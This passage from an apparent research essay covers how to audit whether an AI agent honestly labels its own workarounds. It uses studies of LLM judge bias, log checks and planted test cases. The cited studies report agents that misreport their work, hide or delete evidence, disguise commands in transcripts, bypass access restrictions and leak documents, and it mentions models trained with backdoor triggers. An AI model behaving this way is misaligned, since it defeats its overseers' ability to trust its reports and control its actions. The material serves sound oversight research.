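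In tests with the same two businesses, rearranging the clauses of the question shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms made no clear difference. Answers could also differ between versions of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B 85% of the time, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same answer in only 35% of the comparisons.

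These figures come from one pair of businesses and a question with no known answer, so they don't show how much labels vary on a typical task. Asirvatham and colleagues found far less variation when they rated 300 passages from State of the Union addresses with 100 differently worded prompts. For nine of the ten qualities they measured, the average correlation with the standard prompt was at least 0.84. But correlation doesn't measure whether scores rise or fall overall. If a new wording added ten points to every score, the correlation would still be 1, but the number of passages above a cutoff could change considerably. Such a shift matters more than the correlation in an audit that counts workarounds.

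To measure this variation for a task with one label per unit, Camuffo and colleagues recommend running three to five wordings of the prompt 20 times each on models from two families. That makes 120 to 200 labels per unit, or 24,000 to 40,000 for a sample of 200 episodes. The runs use a temperature of about 1 so that the variation is visible. Researchers following this procedure take the majority label across runs, then across wordings, then across models, and report how often the label changed at each step. They also keep a fixed set of units to relabel whenever the provider changes the model.

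If an episode's label changes when the prompt is reworded, the codebook probably has a gap, so auditors can use these changes to decide what to fix. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small prompt changes altered the labels more often on texts the students had also disagreed about.

Labels that stay the same across runs still need checking. In the humanitarian study, Marston and colleagues report that the reliable models gave each transcript the same label in all seven runs, although the paper's percentages imply a few exceptions. Yet the 14 models they examined closely differed from the human standard on 7% to 18% of labels.

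### Coding what AI agents do

Agent logs are longer than most of the texts in these studies, and the important facts are often in tool calls. The closest evidence comes from research on why groups of AI agents fail at tasks. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues introduced MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. Human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 after repeated revisions to the list, and a model agreed with the experts at 0.77. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to newer agents, reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main failure mode, without correcting for chance.

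Other research suggests that people often disagree about agent failures. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators sorted 536 failures into four categories that could overlap. All three chose the same set of categories in only 52% of cases, with a kappa of 0.57. The hardest category, for agents that repeated themselves or stopped making progress, had a kappa of 0.37. Annotators also seem to have overlooked it, since it accounted for 86 of the 123 labels added in the final review.

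Locating the cause of a failure is also difficult. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement among three annotators before discussion had an alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step caused the failure.

A model can appear to do better than people at coding long transcripts. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts and a model judged failures at four stages. At the first stage, which required finding every invented value in long transcripts, the experts' kappa with each other was 0.40, while the model's kappa with the experts' majority view was 0.71. Across the four stages, the model's kappa ranged from 0.51 to 0.73.

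The two figures aren't directly comparable because a majority makes fewer errors than one person. Suppose several coders each answer a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them have a kappa of 0.36, but each has a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of three others. A model as accurate as the people would therefore seem better than them. The auditors should compare each person with the majority of the others, then compare the model with those same majorities.

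Model coders also need to see the execution logs. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three models tried to identify why an agent system had failed, using only its final response and the correct answer. Without the logs, they had difficulty identifying timeouts and software errors. About 75% of the failures produced a plausible but unusable answer with no error message, so the final response often showed little sign of a problem.

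Failure categories can't substitute for misconduct categories. *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST only to failed runs, which is appropriate for a study of failure. But when the shipping agent gets past a paywall and delivers the price table, the run counts as a success, so nobody would label it.

These studies don't provide a baseline for labeling workarounds, so the auditors have to measure one. They can give an outside model the same codebook and packets for the 200 episodes that the agent and the human coders labeled. If that model finds 14 of the 18 workarounds, the difficulty of the task can't fully explain why the agent reported only six (33% recall).

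## Testing whether a model is more lenient with its own output

If the difficulty of the task can't explain why the shipping agent missed some workarounds, the agent may be lenient toward itself. Either self-attribution bias or self-preference could cause this. A model shows self-attribution bias when it judges the same action more favorably if the conversation presents the action as its own. It shows self-preference when it scores its own outputs above others' outputs by more than an independent judge would, which can happen even if nothing in the prompt shows who produced them. Auditors can avoid most self-attribution bias by moving the action to a new conversation, but self-preference would remain.

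### Judging an action in the conversation that produced it

Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias in ten models by comparing ratings given in the same reply, in a later reply and in a new conversation.

The models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. This task gave the clearest results because the researchers could check the ratings against the software's own tests.

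The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every working patch is rated above every faulty one. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later reply and 0.89 in the same reply, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%.

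The AUROC fell because leniency raised the ratings of faulty patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch, more than those of working ones. Adding a point to every rating wouldn't have changed the AUROC, because the patches would have stayed in the same order.

In another test, the researchers planted code comments that appeared to be instructions from the maintainers to do something unsafe, such as run commands insecurely. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, so every patch had a security flaw. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

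In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these emails 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had sent them. Large differences in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated its own code sometimes reduced the bias, but not consistently.

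Khullar and colleagues tested short, simple tasks and did not study the long, many-step sessions common in agents' work. Only the patch-correctness test had known right answers for both good and bad work. In the simulated office, "bias" means a difference from the rating given in a new conversation, and that rating could itself be too harsh or too lenient.

### Why tests on stored examples look too good

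A developer testing whether a model can review its own code will probably use a stored set of patches with known results. Many of those patches will come from people or other models. The developer can paste each one into an assistant turn, so that the conversation looks exactly as it would in use, and then ask the model to rate it.

Khullar and colleagues ran this kind of test by having Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches. The AUROC was 0.99 in both formats, though the same formats had reduced it to 0.92 and 0.89 when a model rated its own patches. A developer who saw only this test would conclude that the format did no harm. But the bias didn't always disappear when models rated material they hadn't produced. Some ratings still shifted in a set of 200 computer-use situations, such as phishing emails.

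In a new conversation, the model distinguished its own good patches from its bad ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but it did so less well when the patches appeared as its own earlier work. The misunderstanding that caused a bug therefore doesn't explain the difference, since it would have hidden the bug in a new conversation too. Khullar and colleagues think that models recognize their own answers in some way, though they haven't identified how.

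The stored test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong cutoff. Suppose a program accepts any patch rated 8 or higher. In the stored test, 5% of the faulty patches score at least 8 and another 10% score exactly 7. If the model rates its own faulty patches one point higher once the program is in use, the program will accept 15% of them, three times the rate the developer expected.

The test can use stored examples if the model under test produced them. In one of their formats, Khullar and colleagues replayed saved patches to the model that had written them, and the bias appeared. A developer who switches to a new model needs new examples, because a different model produced the old ones.

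The shipping auditors can check for this bias by having the agent label the same 200 episodes three times: in the original conversation, in a new conversation with the full log and the agent's reasoning pasted into the user's turn, and in a new conversation with only the packet the human coders saw. Suppose the agent finds 6 of the 18 workarounds in the original conversation, 11 with the full log and 10 with the packet. Moving to a new conversation then helps the agent find five more workarounds, and removing the reasoning leads it to find only one fewer.

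### When the prompt names the author

A prompt can also state who produced something. Khullar and colleagues showed models unsafe patches in a new conversation and either said the model had written the patch, said another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings across these three conditions were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Telling a model that it wrote the patch had much less effect than putting the patch in the model's own earlier turn.

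*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect. The researchers had ten recent models choose 20 story elements, such as characters and events, from a list of 200, then score sets of choices on four seven-point scales. The sets contained no prose, so a model couldn't favor its own writing style. The researchers described the same set as "your own selection" in one prompt and as the work of "another language model" in another. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the "own" description, whether or not it was true.

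The two findings are closer than they sound, because Chae and colleagues' effect would be about 0.7 points on a ten-point range, slightly more than the differences Khullar and colleagues considered small. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the overall score rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and the score for feasibility fell. Stated authorship seems to matter somewhat more for questions of taste than for the safety of code, but two studies with different models can't establish that.

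Naming another author also causes a problem. Eight of the ten judges gave lower scores when the prompt attributed the output to "another language model" than when it named no author. If auditors told the shipping agent that some episodes came from another agent, it might label those episodes more harshly than usual, which would make it look more lenient with its own. The prompt should therefore not identify who produced an episode.

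### Studies that find self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided early evidence of self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared news summaries written by themselves, each other and people. For any two of the models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100%. For example, GPT-4 might prefer its own summary 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 might prefer its own 60% of the time, but they can't both be right about which model writes better summaries.

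The models could also pick out their own summaries better than chance, with GPT-4 correct 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better at this, the models' preference for their own summaries increased too. On one of two sets of articles, swapping the model names on the summaries made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer the summary labeled with their own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other set, or for Llama 2. These results suggest that recognition contributes to self-preference, but the researchers say they don't prove it.

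A model may also score its own work highly because it scores everything highly, or because its work is good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated these explanations with a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on a score at once. In simplified form, it is:

judge's score = judge's general leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias + error

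Trained people scored 5,364 answers from nine models, and the models scored the answers too. The analysis includes a term for self-bias, which applies only if the judge wrote the answer, and a term for family bias, which applies only if a related model did. With the human scores taken into account, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was harder on its own. GPT and Claude judges also favored answers from related models.

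The effects were small, about 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, but a gap that size could reverse the ranking of two leading models. The human scores were noisy, with an average alpha of 0.28. If they measure quality poorly, some of a good model's real advantage can be counted as self-bias. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced the human scores with the average from models outside the judge's family.

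Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no judgments, which are much closer to category labels. Twelve models checked whether outputs met specific requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. A program could establish the right answer, which left no room for taste. Among the requirements that an output failed, the researchers counted how many the judge wrongly marked as met:

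self-preference ratio = judge's error rate on its own failures / its average error rate on unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 models had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two. For software tests, most of the ratios were clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20.

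The ratio for GPT-5 is less alarming than it looks. GPT-5 judged 97% of all software tests correctly, so it must have made few mistakes about other models' code, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. Its own failures may also have been harder to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest.

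Another test used medical conversations, where many requirements were matters of opinion and the majority vote of five models served as the standard. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points out of 100, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers. Self-preference was stronger for requirements that describe a fault, as a misconduct category like "worked around the restriction" does. In the instruction test, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

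### What remains after better controls

A model has good reason to prefer its own answers if they are usually right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models compare their answers with those of seven other models on math, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. On math questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer, so most of its self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

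A judge could produce similar figures without evaluating anything. Suppose a model has the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs and always votes for its own answer. Its votes are 95% correct, but it also votes for its own answer in all five pairs where that answer is wrong. The program described earlier, which never labels anything a workaround, can likewise score well while missing every workaround, so auditors have to look at the cases where an agent did something wrong.

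Even when a model votes for its own wrong answer, authorship may have little to do with it. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement as often as it voted for its own answer, it shows no self-preference.

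Across four earlier experiments, including the one with news summaries, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant. On the math questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 54% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 34%, which leaves 20 points of self-preference, though from only 20 questions. On the news summaries, GPT-4 gave more of its vote to other models' weaker summaries than to its own.

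This control shows that much of what researchers had called self-preference is difficulty with the task, but a judge that can't recognize wrong answers is still unreliable for oversight. If the shipping agent treats any page that loads as permitted, it will miss workarounds in its own episodes and in other agents'. Roytburg and colleagues' method would correctly find no self-preference, but the agent's labels would still be wrong.

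The two studies also differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before voting, and least often with long reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference with reasoning.

Size and writing style seem to matter as well. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' votes for their own answers with the combined verdict of three other models. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave itself a win rate 41.7 points too high, while the 14-billion-parameter version's was 2.1 points too high. When another model rewrote all the answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's excess fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The three-model verdict agreed with human judgments on only 74% of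 a sample of 100 pairs, so small differences from it don't mean much.

Self-preference largely disappeared in two other studies. Before Chae and colleagues added any authors' names, seven of their ten judges gave their own story choices higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also ranked its choices among the best. After the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average effect was close to zero.

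The reanalysis by Żatuchin, described earlier, found no clear preference for a model's own text after adjusting for how much the judges as a group liked each model's text and how much each judge liked model-written text in general. The test would have detected a 5-point preference 97% of the time, but it can't rule out one below about 4 points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result bears on that business.

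The critics have shown that a model's high score for its own work is not, by itself, evidence of bias. But some self-preference remains under Roytburg and colleagues' control, and some appears in Pombal and colleagues' tests with objective answers. The direction of the bias also varies between judges. Żatuchin describes a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality, and eight favored their own while nine favored the other model's. None of these studies measured how models label their own misconduct, so the shipping auditors have to test their own agent.

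### The crossed design

Comparing the agent with human coders on its own episodes can't show whether it is lenient toward itself or toward everyone. A crossed design adds a second agent. Agent A, the shipping agent, and independent coders both label episodes from A and from agent B, which another developer built. In this invented example, the table shows the share of episodes that each of them labels as workarounds:

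| | A's episodes | B's episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coders | 9% | 10% |
| Agent A | 4% | 8% |
| Shortfall in A's count | 5 points | 2 points |

A finds 2 points fewer workarounds than the coders even in B's episodes, so that much is general leniency. The remaining difference is leniency toward itself:

leniency toward itself = (9 − 4) − (10 − 8) = 3 points

If the auditors had seen only the first column, they might have attributed all 5 points to self-leniency. The coders found almost no difference between the two agents, but A's labels alone showed 4% for A and 8% for B, which would have led the auditors to conclude that A behaves twice as well.

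The 3 points may include both self-attribution bias and self-preference. If A labeled its own episodes in the original conversations and B's in new ones, the auditors can separate the two effects by having a fresh copy of A label A's episodes from the same packets the coders used. Suppose the fresh copy finds workarounds in 6% of them, which reduces the shortfall to 3 points. Subtracting the 2 points of general leniency leaves 1 point that could be self-preference. The other 2 of the original 3 points come from the move out of the original conversation, provided that the evidence was the same.

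### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes the coders are equally strict with both agents. If they wrongly label an extra 1% of A's episodes as workarounds, the true rate is 8%, and the estimate of self-leniency falls from 3 points to 2. Hiding the agents' names helps, but coders may still recognize an agent by its way of working.

It also assumes that A's workarounds are as easy to recognize as B's. If most of B's workarounds involve stolen passwords, while A tends to find old web addresses, A may miss more of its own workarounds because they are less obvious. Giving both agents the same tasks on the same websites makes the episodes more similar, but the agents could still use different workarounds.

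Labeling both sets of episodes with a third model, C, which produced neither, can test whether A's episodes are harder to label. Suppose C finds workarounds in 5% of A's episodes and 9% of B's, which gives shortfalls of 4 points and 1 point. C also does 3 points worse on A's episodes, so difficulty could explain all of A's apparent leniency toward its own output. If C's shortfalls are about the same for both agents, the evidence that A is lenient with itself is much stronger. C should not be closely related to either agent, because shared errors or family bias could distort the comparison.

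B should be unrelated to A for the same reason. If A is also lenient with the output of related models and B is one of them, the second column will include some of that leniency. The auditors will mistake it for general leniency and underestimate how lenient A is with its own output.

Subtracting percentage points also assumes that general leniency lowers both agents' totals by the same number of points. It may instead remove the same proportion of workarounds. A misses one-fifth of B's workarounds, so if it missed the same proportion of its own, it would report 7.2%. It reports 4%, which leaves 3.2 points of self-leniency, almost the same as the earlier estimate.

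The choice between subtraction and the proportional calculation matters more if the agents behave very differently. Suppose workarounds make up 40% of B's episodes and A labels 32% as workarounds. General leniency would then be 8 points, and subtraction would give A a self-leniency of −3 points, as if it were stricter with its own episodes than with B's. The proportional calculation would still give 3.2 points. Auditors should report both results if the agents' rates are far apart.

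The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose that, in 200 random episodes from each agent, A misses 12 workarounds and raises two false alarms in its own episodes, and misses six and raises two in B's. A then undercounts workarounds by 5 percentage points in its own episodes and by 2 in B's. The 95% margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 4.5 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 episodes from each agent and the same error rates, the 95% interval would be about 1 to 5 points. Drawing extra episodes from those A labeled as workarounds would reduce the work, as long as the auditors weight both samples correctly.

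Even a precise result compares A with only one other agent. Żatuchin calculated that adding models helps more than adding trials in a similar design where every model judges every other. Eight models with 200 choices per cell would detect a 5-point self-preference about as often as five models with 3,000. The shipping auditors would also learn more from a few hundred episodes from each of several agents than from thousands more from B, although every agent would still need enough workarounds to count.

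### People who rate their own work

Therapists also tend to be lenient when they rate their own sessions. In 2009, Martino and colleagues compared ratings from therapists, supervisors and independent observers of sessions that used motivational enhancement therapy, a method for treating substance use. The three groups agreed reasonably well on whether the therapist had used several basic techniques. But the therapists gave themselves higher ratings than the observers did for how closely and skillfully they had followed the method.

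The supervisors were also more generous than the observers, although they weren't rating their own sessions, so some of the therapists' generosity may not have come from self-interest. But supervisors may want their staff to look good, so they aren't a neutral comparison. Asking the therapists to rate strangers' sessions as well would have helped separate these explanations, as B's episodes do in the shipping audit.

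In 2015, Hogue and colleagues compared therapists' and observers' ratings of 157 sessions with adolescents. The therapists overestimated their use of two kinds of treatment. For family therapy, their ratings tracked the observers' fairly well, with a reliability of 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioral therapy, reliability was only 0.06. Subtracting the average overestimate could make the family therapy ratings more useful, but it couldn't show which sessions had included the other techniques.

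## Testing whether the labels measure what they claim to

The tests so far treat the label that human coders settle on as correct. But coders can agree with each other and with the agent, and all be wrong. Suppose a website refuses the shipping agent's request for the table, and the agent tells the user and stops. Earlier in the session, though, it started a script that keeps trying other addresses, and that night the script downloads the table. The coders' packet contains only the agent's own tool calls, so the agent and all three coders wrongly choose "stopped and reported". Finding the mistake would take evidence from outside the packet, such as the website's access records.

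### Checking labels against recorded events

The easiest outside evidence to get is usually a record that software makes automatically. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine work modes, such as building something new, fixing something broken or analyzing data. The researchers then compared these labels with automatic logs of whether each session added or deleted any lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the logs.

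This is good evidence that the model rarely labels a session as coding when no coding took place. But the figure is a form of precision, so it leaves out sessions that changed code and got some other label. It also depends on how common code changes are overall. If 85% of all sessions changed code, coding labels assigned at random would match the logs 85% of the time. An auditor should therefore also report how often sessions with other labels changed code.

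The check can't distinguish building from fixing either, because both change code. A classifier that swapped those two labels in every session would score just as well. The study found that fixing fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, but a record of changed lines can't confirm that. Anthropic also compared its classifiers' labels with those of a strong reference model, and they matched on most sessions. The researchers warn that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

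In the shipping audit, records can settle some parts of the definition of "worked around the restriction" but not others:

| Part of the definition | Record to check | What a coder still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The site refused the agent | The site's error response | Nothing |
| The agent used a credential that nobody gave it | The tokens in its requests and the list of tokens issued for the task | Nothing, if the list is complete |
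| The agent took a step toward the denied result | Later requests and the data that came back | Whether it was the same result |
| No written permission covered the route | The instructions and documents available at the time | Whether their wording covers the route |

A program can check the second row for all 10,000 episodes, so the result has no sampling error. Suppose it finds 80 episodes in which the agent used a token it had not been issued, and the agent labeled 48 of them as workarounds. Its recall for this kind of workaround is 60%, well above the 33% that the auditors estimated for all kinds. Using someone else's token is a blatant violation, so the agent may recognize it more easily than using an old web address. A log check that covers only blatant cases would overestimate the agent's overall recall.

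The table has no row for motive because the logs don't record it. The line that shows the agent opening the old address is the same whether the agent was trying to avoid paying or had misread the documentation. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. From 20,574 real coding sessions, they used a model to find and label 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The cause was labeled "Cannot Determine" in 27% of all episodes, and in 48% of those where the agent had misreported its own work, since the logs showed that the report was wrong but often not why.

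Events missing from a log can also mislead a coder. Tang and colleagues inspected an early set of extracted episodes and found that the model sometimes blamed the agent because a file or tool call was absent from the log. The agent might have opened the file without the log recording it.

### Which records to trust

An agent's final report is a poor substitute for a log. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, the most common problem was overstated success.

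Reports also leave out most of the agent's actions. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a typical report referred to about one in eleven of them. Much of this omission is ordinary summarizing, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But a coder who labels an episode from the report alone won't learn about a workaround that the agent left out.

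The files an agent leaves behind can also be misleading. The agents in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) worked in folders where a planted file could run in place of a normal software module. They triggered it in 62 trials and showed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security issue, and some of those falsely said that the planted code had not run. Agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the file that marked the event, so that only independent file-system logs still showed what had happened.

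Agents can also tamper with a transcript. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recounts that the agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined. According to OpenAI, the tampering it found never reached the logs used by its graders and monitors. The shipping auditors should likewise use records that the agent can't write to, such as the website's access log.

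Even with a good log, someone has to decide whether it supports a given claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules where they could, such as matching a file name, and gave most of the remaining claims to a model. They checked 99 of the model's decisions by hand. The model judged that the log supported 67% of the claims, compared with 36% for the human reader, and kappa was only 0.19. In 37 cases only the model found support, and in seven only the human did. One agent had written "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running them. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A log check that relies on a model's judgment needs the same validation as the labels it checks.

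### Planting cases with a known label

A rare kind of conduct may not appear in logs often enough to test. Auditors can instead create cases whose right label they know in advance. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted defects, such as security problems, in five sets of files and asked agents based on twelve models to review the files.

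The researchers checked the planted cases before using them. For each defect, they listed every file and line that a reviewer would need. A model that saw only those files had to report the defect, and had to stop reporting it once the researchers removed the problem. Every file on the list also had to be necessary. In the main test, agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the evidence and 2% when they hadn't, so the planted cases measured whether an agent had read the evidence.

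A program also worked out which files each agent had opened. It counted a file as read if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs they claimed a full review, and in another 28% they didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

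The shipping auditors could build two versions of a test website where an old address still serves the paid table. The documentation in the first version tells automated clients to use that address if the main one refuses them, while the documentation in the second doesn't mention it. An agent that uses the old address after a refusal has taken a permitted alternative in the first version and worked around the restriction in the second. If it gives both episodes the same label, it isn't applying the permission rule. The auditors know the right labels from how they built the site, so they don't have to rely on another coder's opinion.

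The agent has to do the task itself and then label its own episode. If the auditors paste a finished log into a new conversation, the test won't detect any self-attribution bias. They need the permitted version of the task as much as the one with the planted violation, because an agent that labeled everything a workaround would catch every violation.

Planted cases are weak evidence of how often something happens in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to be demanding because agents didn't reliably cut corners on simpler ones, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. They warn against applying their rates to all agent tasks. An agent might also recognize the test website and label its episodes more carefully than usual, which would inflate its score. Auditors can also plant only the violations they have thought of.

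### Watching the "other" category

A growing "other" category can reveal conduct that nobody anticipated. Tang and colleagues used theirs to revise their codebook. Two researchers sorted 100 episodes and drafted categories for what had gone wrong and why, with a catch-all in each list. A model applied the draft to all the episodes. The researchers then read ten episodes from each category, paying particular attention to the catch-alls, and split, merged or redefined categories. They stopped after three rounds, when they saw nothing more to change. In the final labels, "Other / Emerging" held 0.34% of the episodes, or about 55.

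The two catch-all categories in that study point to different problems. "Other / Emerging" was nearly empty, so the list seems to cover the ways agents went wrong. More than a quarter of the causes were labeled "Cannot Determine", and rewriting the list of causes wouldn't help with those because the logs lack the evidence. The shipping coders note whether they mean "other" or "can't tell", so the auditors can track the two separately.

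A small "other" category suggests that new behavior is rare only if coders use "other" when no listed category fits. The study of humanitarian interviews found that models tend to pick the nearest listed category instead. The auditors can test for this by deleting a category, such as "asked permission", from the codebook and having the agent relabel 100 episodes that clearly belong there. Most should move to "other". If 80 of them are labeled "stopped and reported", the agent is forcing episodes into the listed categories, and a small "other" category is weak evidence that new behavior is rare.

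The auditors should repeat these checks as the agent changes. Tang and colleagues found that violations of developers' explicit instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share from faulty code fell. If the share of episodes labeled "other" rises from 1% to 4% after a model update and the codebook hasn't changed, someone should read those episodes before comparing the new counts with the old ones.

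### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

Self-labels would be worth having despite their problems if a model had information about its behavior that an outside coder couldn't get. An agent may still have access to reasoning that was never logged, and it might also have more general information about how it tends to behave.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested the general kind of knowledge with nine evaluations of behavior. One measured, for each subject of an exam, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model had to predict those rates. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for six small and medium models, and for three leading models both with and without extra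 reasoning, which gave twelve entries in total.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
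| The model about "capable AI agents in general", shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the exact items, averaged | 0.35 |
| The measured behavior of other models, averaged | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, but removing the model itself from the question did not make the predictions worse. A model's predictions also fitted other models' behavior (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general, which they could have learned from text about AI assistants.

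Asking models about themselves rather than a generic agent clearly lowered the rates they predicted on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. The difference was 15 percentage points, or 9 points when the models could see the exact items. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating, but the difference is in the same direction as the shipping agent's errors.

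The study doesn't completely rule out self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, a model's predictions from the exact items still added a little information. In some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that each had almost no distinctive behavior to know about. In the agent evaluations, the models saw only the opening of a task and had to guess how a long interaction would go.

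*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used questionnaires instead of predictions. Earlier studies had given models personality tests written for people, and the tests themselves might have caused the poor results. Contreras wrote 300 questions about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to everyday prompts. Three models rated all the replies for the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample.

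The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, while ratings by humans and by model judges correlated at 0.51. So the human raters and model judges could see real differences in behavior that the questionnaires didn't measure. The human ratings were most reliable for guardedness (how cautious a model is), yet there they correlated with the models' own answers at −0.14. Only verbosity showed some agreement, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance.

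The questionnaire answers were very consistent, with reliability scores of at least 0.93 out of 1, but they were still not valid measurements. Responsiveness, which covers how well a model engages with a request and adapts to it, shows the danger of checking models only against other models. Self-descriptions of this trait correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who had used only the model judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. The statistical evidence for this gap is weak, so it is better taken as a warning than as an established effect.

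In both studies, models answered questions about their tendencies. Labeling a finished act is a different task because the model can read the log, so the correlation of 0.04 can't be used to estimate how accurate self-labels are.

To test whether the agent has inside knowledge of its finished acts, the auditors can use episodes from the test website, where they know the right labels. The agent and an unrelated model each label both models' episodes, working from the same logs. If the agent is right more often than the other model about its own episodes but not about the other model's, it probably has some information about itself that the logs don't contain. If it is right more often about both, it is just better at labeling.

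### Evidence that models can report on themselves

Other research shows that training can make models report things about themselves that they otherwise leave out or deny. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński trained copies of one model to have seven hidden behaviors. One copy switched to French when the prompt contained a rare marker, and another added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. The researchers knew what each copy had learned, so they could check whether it described itself correctly.

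Their method first looks for a pattern inside the model that corresponds to the new behavior:

behavior direction = average internal activity on the training examples − average internal activity on ordinary prompts

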